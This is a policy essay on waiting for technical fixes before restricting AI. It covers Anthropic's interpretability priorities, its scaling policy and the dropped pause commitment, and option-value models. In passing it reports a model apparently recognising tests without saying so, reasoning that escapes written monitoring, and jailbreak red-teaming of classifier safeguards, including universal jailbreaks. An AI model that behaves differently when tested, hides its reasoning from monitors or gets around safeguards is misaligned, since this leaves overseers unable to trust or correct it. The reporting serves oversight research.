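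Anthropic used the tool before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and found cases where the model appeared to believe it was being tested but did not say so. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in actual use. The tool's descriptions can be wrong because its training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful explanation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods.

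In December 2026, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts. Over the previous year, the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two of its priorities are detecting bad intentions that a model does not state and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

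*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already made a similar change, moving from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to practical problems where it could measure progress.

Anthropic may still meet the 2027 goal under the new priorities. A team can detect problems without understanding the whole model, and practical work may be a faster way to do it. But Lindsey says the task is getting harder because safety staff often look for problems by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's.

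It will be hard to tell whether Anthropic has reached its goal, because Amodei did not define "most", "reliably" or "model problems". A tool that finds 60 of 100 known flaws has found most of them, but few people would call it reliable, and nobody knows how many flaws remain undiscovered. A target detection rate for flaws hidden by independent testers would be much easier to check.

Amodei argued that governments should not yet require companies to scan their models, because "it's not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". That is a fair point about a technique at such an early stage. His essay names no pending law that would have required scans, so he was advising against a future rule, which is weaker than postponing an existing one.

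He also supported government action to get developers to disclose their safety practices, and U.S. restrictions on exports of AI chips to China. He argued that a lead of one or two years over China could give interpretability researchers time to catch up. Amodei thus wanted a restriction on another country to allow time for a technical fix, whereas Weinberg had described a technical fix as allowing time for social change.

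### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, came much closer to an actual restriction. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stronger protection against misuse and theft.

According to PC Gamer, the original text said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* (2026), an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes it as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

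This reversed the terms of Samuel Berger's promise on landmines, because failure would have triggered the restriction instead of cancelling it. The commitment resembled a technology-forcing law, but the company had written it and could repeal it.

The policy worked at the first level that required much new engineering. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards for its more capable models. These are meant mainly to stop people with modest resources from making chemical or biological weapons. They include classifiers, which are AI models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers. Anthropic (2026) reports that the policy pushed it to develop these and that the cost was reasonable.

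Anthropic had published test results for the classifiers early that year. Outside testers spent more than 3,000 hours on a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets a model to answer a range of forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests, so the company built a more practical version. In an automated test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against an unprotected model and 4.4% against the protected one. The protected model refused harmless requests only slightly more often, but running costs rose by nearly a quarter.

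Anthropic then invited the public to attack the improved system. The safeguards blocked the great majority of attempts, but within a week four participants had passed all eight levels of the challenge, at least one of them with a universal method.

Nobody has a good measure of how well such filters work in real use, because people who get past one have little reason to report it and a company can count only the attempts it notices. The benefit also depends on how much an unprotected model would have helped. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised laboratory trial with 153 novices. Help from AI models made no significant difference to how many completed a core set of tasks, though newer models may help more.

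### Why Anthropic changed the policy

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer included the commitment to pause. It gave three main reasons.

Anthropic could not always tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies took so much time that more powerful models were available before the studies ended. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution when it was unsure, but found that inconclusive evidence did little to persuade other companies or governments to act.

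The company also cited a political climate that favoured economic growth and competitiveness over AI safety. It had hoped for government help by the time models reached the higher levels, but governments had moved slowly.

Finally, Anthropic thought one company might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. It quoted RAND, a research institute that had called the strongest level of protection against theft by hostile states "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have written easy definitions for the higher levels, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose. It mentioned "heightened competition" in a separate statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost.

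These reasons are plausible, and the last one resembles the problem that car makers and CFC producers faced before governments set limits for everyone. A developer that pauses alone may lose customers to a less careful rival. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors and that some later safeguards might be more than a single company could achieve. When it dropped its commitment to pause, it cited late safeguards and rivals that were not waiting, which are the conditions in which such a commitment is most useful.

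Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers believe Anthropic broke its word. Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy to change, and that it acted before its models reached the higher levels. If its models had not reached those levels, Anthropic never ignored a pause that its own rules required. But it did remove a restriction that might have applied later. Of the four developer cases, this is the only one in which a developer removed a definite limit because the fix was not expected in time.

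The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires a risk report every three to six months and a public list of safety goals, which the company describes as non-binding. Anthropic had issued three further versions by the end of May, according to the policy's web page.

Outside experts must review the risk reports in certain circumstances, and early reviews have been limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They call their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.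 They expect future reviews to have different terms.

Anthropic's original policy also influenced other developers and lawmakers. The company notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that California and New York have since passed laws requiring large developers to publish one. Those laws make it easier to see what a company has promised, but they do not replace the pause, because a developer can publish a framework without committing to pause.

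## When is waiting for a fix the better choice, and does AI differ?

A government may be right to wait for a technical fix even if engineers break most of their promises. The choice also depends on how much harm people suffer in the meantime, what people would give up under a limit, and whether anyone could reverse the decision later.

### The case for waiting

An early rule can aim at the wrong thing, like Congress's requirement for a type of biofuel that hardly anyone could make. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and later executive decisions undid these restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight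 First Amendment Institute, 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan used this history to warn against restricting what AI companies can release.

Early rules can also stop companies from making useful products, and nobody can count the products that were never made. Thierer (2025), in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, credits light American regulation of the internet in the 1990s with a digital economy that added $2.6 trillion in value in 2022, about 10% of GDP. Thierer works for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He does not estimate how much of that sum stricter rules would have prevented, but even 1% would be $26 billion a year. He also worries that start-ups cannot afford lawyers for fifty sets of state rules. State legislators introduced more than 900 AI bills in the first three months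 of 2025.

Finally, rules can be hard to undo. Large companies that have paid to comply may defend a rule because it keeps out competitors, according to a 2025 article in the National Law Review. Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests that Congress has the best chance of replacing state laws if it acts before they become deeply entrenched.

The history of promised fixes gives less support to this last point. American officials cancelled limits on landmines and cluster munitions with a memo, and the EU postponed its AI duties at short notice. But a company cannot recover what it spent complying with a rule that is later withdrawn.

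### Collingridge's dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in 1980. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes him as saying, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." While a technology is new, people could change it cheaply, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do, changing it has become slow and expensive.

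*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology becomes harder to control partly because people and institutions adjust to it and come to depend on it. Once a coal plant opens, for example, the town has jobs and tax revenue to defend.

A promised fix seems to resolve the dilemma, because it matters less that a product is entrenched if engineers can later remove the harm and leave the product in place. But if the fix fails, the government has to impose a limit that more people now have reason to oppose.

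Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong, and to keep alternatives available. He distrusted technical experts, whom he thought too optimistic. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, lists his warning signs of an inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

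A carbon capture plant has all four. AI is a mixed case. A developer can change a model's software quickly, but companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars in data centre investment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts. Investors who have paid for those buildings will want to keep them in use.

### What is it worth to keep a choice open?

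Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, gave economists a way to value flexibility. A planner who can build on a wild valley now or later may not yet know how much people will come to value it. The planner can still build next year if the valley turns out to be worth little, but nobody can restore it after construction if it turns out to be worth a lot. Leaving the valley alone for now therefore has extra value, even to a planner who does not mind taking risks.

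Economists call this extra worth quasi-option value. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if there is uncertainty, something irreversible, and a chance to learn more.

In the valley example, waiting means not building, so the theory supports a restriction. It can support postponing a restriction only if the restriction is the irreversible step. Often restricting and not restricting are both partly irreversible. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023), which models the timing of pollution rules, includes both the money a rule commits and the lasting benefit of the damage it avoids.

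An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose a product does harm worth either 10 units a year or nothing, with equal probability, and a limit on it would cost 4 units a year. In five years, everyone will learn whether the product is harmful. The decision covers 25 years. Average harm is 5 units a year, so a limit looks slightly better than none.

| Can the government lift the limit? | Would a limit in year five still stop the harm? | Expected cost of a limit now | Expected cost of waiting five years |
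|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 60 | 65 |
| No | Yes | 100 | 65 |
| Yes | No | 60 | 125 |
| No | No | 100 | 125 |

A limit that the government can lift costs 20 over the first five years. It then has a one-in-two chance of having to continue for another 20 years at a cost of 80, which adds 40 on average. Waiting causes an expected harm of 25 over the first five years, plus the same average cost of 40 for a possible later limit. If the government cannot lift the limit, it costs 4 a year for all 25 years. If a later limit would come too late, waiting exposes people to an average harm of 5 a year for all 25 years.

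Waiting is better only in the second row, where the limit is permanent and the harm is not. The speed of learning also matters. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reports that waiting can be the best climate policy if scientists learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but acting early is better if learning is slow and tipping points are close.

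### A simple model of waiting for a fix

The next illustration adds a promised fix and treats the harm as known. These numbers are also invented:

- Without a limit, the product does harm worth *h* = 10 a year.
- A limit would prevent all the harm at a cost of *c* = 4 a year.
- The fix is due in *T* = 5 years and has a probability *p* = 0.2 of arriving.
- If it fails, there is a probability *q* = 0.75 that the limit slips by another *L* = 10 years.

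If the fix arrives, it removes the harm for free, and the government lifts any limit. Compared with acting now, waiting costs an extra

(*h* − *c*) × (*T* + (1 − *p*) × *q* × *L*)

Each year without a limit brings a loss of 10 instead of 4, a difference of 6. The first five such years are certain, and the limit is then delayed by an average of 0.8 × 0.75 × 10 = 6 more years. Waiting therefore adds an average loss of 6 × 11 = 66.

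If the fix has an 80% chance of arriving, the average slip falls to 1.5 years and the loss to 39. If the fix is certain to arrive, the loss is still 30. A higher chance reduces the loss from waiting but never makes waiting the better choice, because a government that acts now will get the fix too. The promise of a fix is therefore not enough to justify postponing a limit that is already worth imposing and easy to lift.

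A firm deadline also matters more here than a promising technology. Raising the chance of a fix from 20% to 80% saves 27. Making sure the limit starts on time if the fix fails saves 36, with the chance of a fix still at 20%.

### What can reverse the result?

**The harm may be smaller than people think.** If it is only 3 a year, less than the limit costs, waiting saves 11 instead of losing 66. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises lawmakers to focus on "marginal risk", the danger AI adds to what people already face from older technology such as search engines. By that standard, *h* should leave out any harm that would happen without AI.

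**A limit may prevent only part of the harm.** If a limit imposes a burden of 4 and the harm it targets is 10, it has to prevent at least 40% of that harm to be worth having. Kapoor and Narayanan think restrictions on the leading AI companies would soon fail this kind of test, because other developers can match those companies' models within months.

**The limit may be hard to lift.** Suppose it stays in place for 20 years after a fix makes it pointless. Acting now then has an extra expected cost of 4 × 20 × *p*, where *p* is the chance of a fix. If that chance is 20%, acting now is still better. Above 60%, waiting is better. The choice therefore depends on the odds of a fix, which it doesn't in the basic model.

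**A limit may change the chance of a fix.** Suppose the costs continue for 30 years after the fix is due. Waiting lowers the total cost by 33 if a limit would cut the chance of a fix from 80% to 20%, but raises it by 138 if a limit would increase the chance from 20% to 80%. Limits on exhaust fumes and CFCs led companies to return to fixes they had neglected. A ban on training large AI models could instead lower the chance of a fix if researchers need such models to study how to make them safe. A rule that allowed research but restricted release would be less likely to do so.

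### Can people learn about AI's harms without releasing it?

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) gives a careful formal argument for letting AI spread quickly. Some harms appear only when many people use a technology, so slower adoption can delay learning about them.

His model has two periods. Suppose full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but there is a 40% chance that it also does damage worth 3. A period of full use then loses 0.2 on average (1 − 0.4 × 3), so a regulator who expected to learn nothing would refuse it. But if full use in the first period shows whether the system is harmful, the regulator can withdraw a harmful system and keep a safe one. If later benefits count for 90% as much as present ones, the 60% chance of keeping a safe system adds 0.54 (0.9 × 0.6), and the overall gain is 0.34.

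The argument depends on being able to withdraw the system. If nobody can, the second period also brings an average loss of 0.2, and the gain of 0.34 becomes a loss of 0.38. Gans finds that irreversibility should make an optimistic regulator more cautious, although a pessimistic one may still want a limited trial.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, recommend gradual adoption. In their model, people learn whether a technology is dangerous only as time passes, however many industries use it, so adopting it faster doesn't speed up learning. If a disaster happens, some industries that have adopted the technology cannot switch back. A technology that improves faster should often spread more slowly, because it can do more damage as it becomes more capable. They suggest that banning the most dangerous uses until the risk has fallen might help.

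So the two models disagree largely about where people learn. For AI, the evidence partly supports Gans's assumption, because tests before release do not reliably predict risks in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem an "evaluation gap".

However, the same gap weakens any promise that a fix will work, because a developer cannot rely on laboratory results to prove it. For some dangers, learning from real-world use is unacceptable. An imperfect test of whether a model helps people make a biological weapon is better than waiting for an attack.

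### Which AI releases can anyone take back?

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can change it for every user at once, whereas somebody has to find and destroy each unexploded bomblet in an olive grove. Microsoft used this advantage in 2023 after its new assistant, Bing Chat, threatened some users.

Developers can't recall an open-weight model after release, because they have published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can copy the model and run it without supervision, and its safeguards are fairly easy to remove. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for research on testing for the worst misuse before release, including by deliberately retraining a model to do harm. But a blanket restriction would sacrifice the substantial benefits of open weights, especially for researchers and companies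 with little money.

Even a model that its developer can withdraw may do permanent damage. Switching it off will not recover stolen data or contain a pathogen that somebody has already released. A regulator has to consider whether anyone can reverse the harm, as well as whether the developer can withdraw the model.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather rely on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from attacks. They recommend, for example, better screening of orders for synthetic biological material and more help for hospitals and power grids that cannot defend their own computers. These measures work no matter who built the model. They also reduce *h* without a limit, which strengthens the case for waiting if governments pay for them. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has done little of this so far.

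Resilience can also make a short delay in a model's release more useful. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that government evaluations before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare.

### Faster fixes and faster-moving targets

AI may also speed up its own fixes. AI agents have already found training methods that reduce known safety failures, and developers can install new software without building a factory. Some AI fixes may therefore have a better delivery rate than capture plants and munitions have had.

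But developers now use AI for major parts of their safety and oversight work, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which calls for ways to verify that the supervising systems are trustworthy. One flaw shared by a model and its supervisor could make both fail, as with the M85's main fuze and its backup.

AI also changes faster than cars or bomblets do. When ChatGPT launched in late 2022, leading models could not reliably write working software from a simple request, but three years later they could. A five-year wait for a fix would span several generations of models, and a fix that works on one generation may not work on the next.

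Suppose a harm starts at 2 a year and doubles annually, and a limit that would prevent it costs 4 a year. In the first year the limit costs more than the harm it prevents. But over five years the harm adds up to 62, compared with 20 for the limit. The total is lowest, at 18, if the government waits two years and then imposes the limit. That works only if it notices the growth and has a limit ready.

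### How much evidence should come first?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the choice an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer serious harm first.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that waiting for evidence can prevent it from appearing, because companies hold much of the information and have little reason to publish it. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on what went wrong with Bing Chat.

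They also warn that a clean record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986. At 95% confidence, nine successes in a row cannot rule out a 28% chance of disaster on each flight. Counting all 24 earlier flights by the shuttle fleet lowers that figure only to about 12%. A good record is even less informative about an AI model more capable than any before it.

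Casper and colleagues point out that some recent objections to AI rules closely resemble those made decades ago by opponents of tobacco and climate policy. The resemblance is a good reason to ask who benefits from delay, but it does not make the objections wrong. People sometimes fear a harm that never comes, as when they feared that catalytic converters would produce dangerous sulphates.

Their main proposal is rules that produce evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also favours such rules, including public disclosure, access for outside researchers and reports of harmful incidents. These rules cost much less than a ban, and they should appeal to people who want to wait, because waiting has option value only if somebody learns something. Thierer's proposed moratorium on new AI mandates could block them, depending on how Congress wrote it.

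### Terms that make a deferral credible

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of when companies should adopt AI, cites three conditions for a delay to count as a real option. The decision-maker must have a credible right to act later, face limited losses in the meantime, and have a meaningful decision to make at the end. Many delays in imposing restrictions have not met all three.

| Restriction and date | Who had to prove what | Evidence | Default at the deadline | Who could change the terms |
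|---|---|---|---|---|
| US car standards, 1975 | Carmakers, that the technology was not available | Test cars, 50,000 miles | Limit applies | EPA for one year, or Congress |
| Ban on using old US cluster munitions, after 2018 | Pentagon, that new weapons met its 1% limit | Its own tests | Limit applies | Pentagon |
| US signature of the landmine ban, 2006 | Pentagon, that alternatives were "suitable" | Not stated | No restriction | President |
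| EU emission limit for power plants, 2015 review | European Commission, that capture was safe and feasible | Demonstration plants | No limit | EU lawmakers |
| EU duties for high-risk AI, 2027 and 2028 | Nobody | None needed | Duties apply | European Parliament and national governments |
| Anthropic's pause, no date | Anthropic, that its safeguards were ready | Mostly laboratory tests | Pause | Anthropic |

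The company or department that wants more time should normally bear the burden of proof, because it usually has the data. Somebody independent still has to check the data. In Lebanon, outsiders had to dig up M85s to find out that the maker's figure was wrong.

**Field evidence** is harder to get for AI, since testers may have to release a model to learn how it behaves. A developer can reduce the danger by releasing the model in stages, first to a small group, then to the public on the developer's own servers, and only then, if at all, as open weights. The regulator should set the pass mark before the first stage. Ordinary failure rates are also less informative when attackers search for the one request that gets past a filter.

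**The default** is what happens if nobody can agree. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* recommends using a 2004 American law as a model. That law restricted new safety rules for commercial spaceflight during a "learning period", which Congress meant to end in 2012 but has extended several times. The law also dealt with an easier problem, because the restriction mainly concerned the safety of people who had chosen to board. Regulators could still protect the public and restrict a design that had killed or seriously injured someone.

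In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed "temporary pause" on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Institute for Law & AI says the proposal would have eliminated nearly all targeted state regulation of AI without replacing it. When a moratorium like this expires, regulators only regain the power to write rules, which can take years, whereas the duties the EU has deferred start automatically when the deferral ends.

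The power to waive a deadline is safest with somebody who does not gain from the delay. Banning waivers would be a mistake, because a deadline can turn out to be impossible or unnecessary. When EPA gave carmakers an extra year, it set interim limits that still made new cars much cleaner. A regulator could similarly let a company keep selling access to an AI model but forbid it to publish the model's weights.

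An expiry date makes a limit easier to lift, which partly addresses the worry about premature rules, but it also lets opponents end the limit by doing nothing. That risk is tolerable when a product's maker can withdraw it and people can repair its harms. Nobody can recall model weights once they are released, so for them it makes more sense to keep the limit in force until the developer has shown that the fix works.
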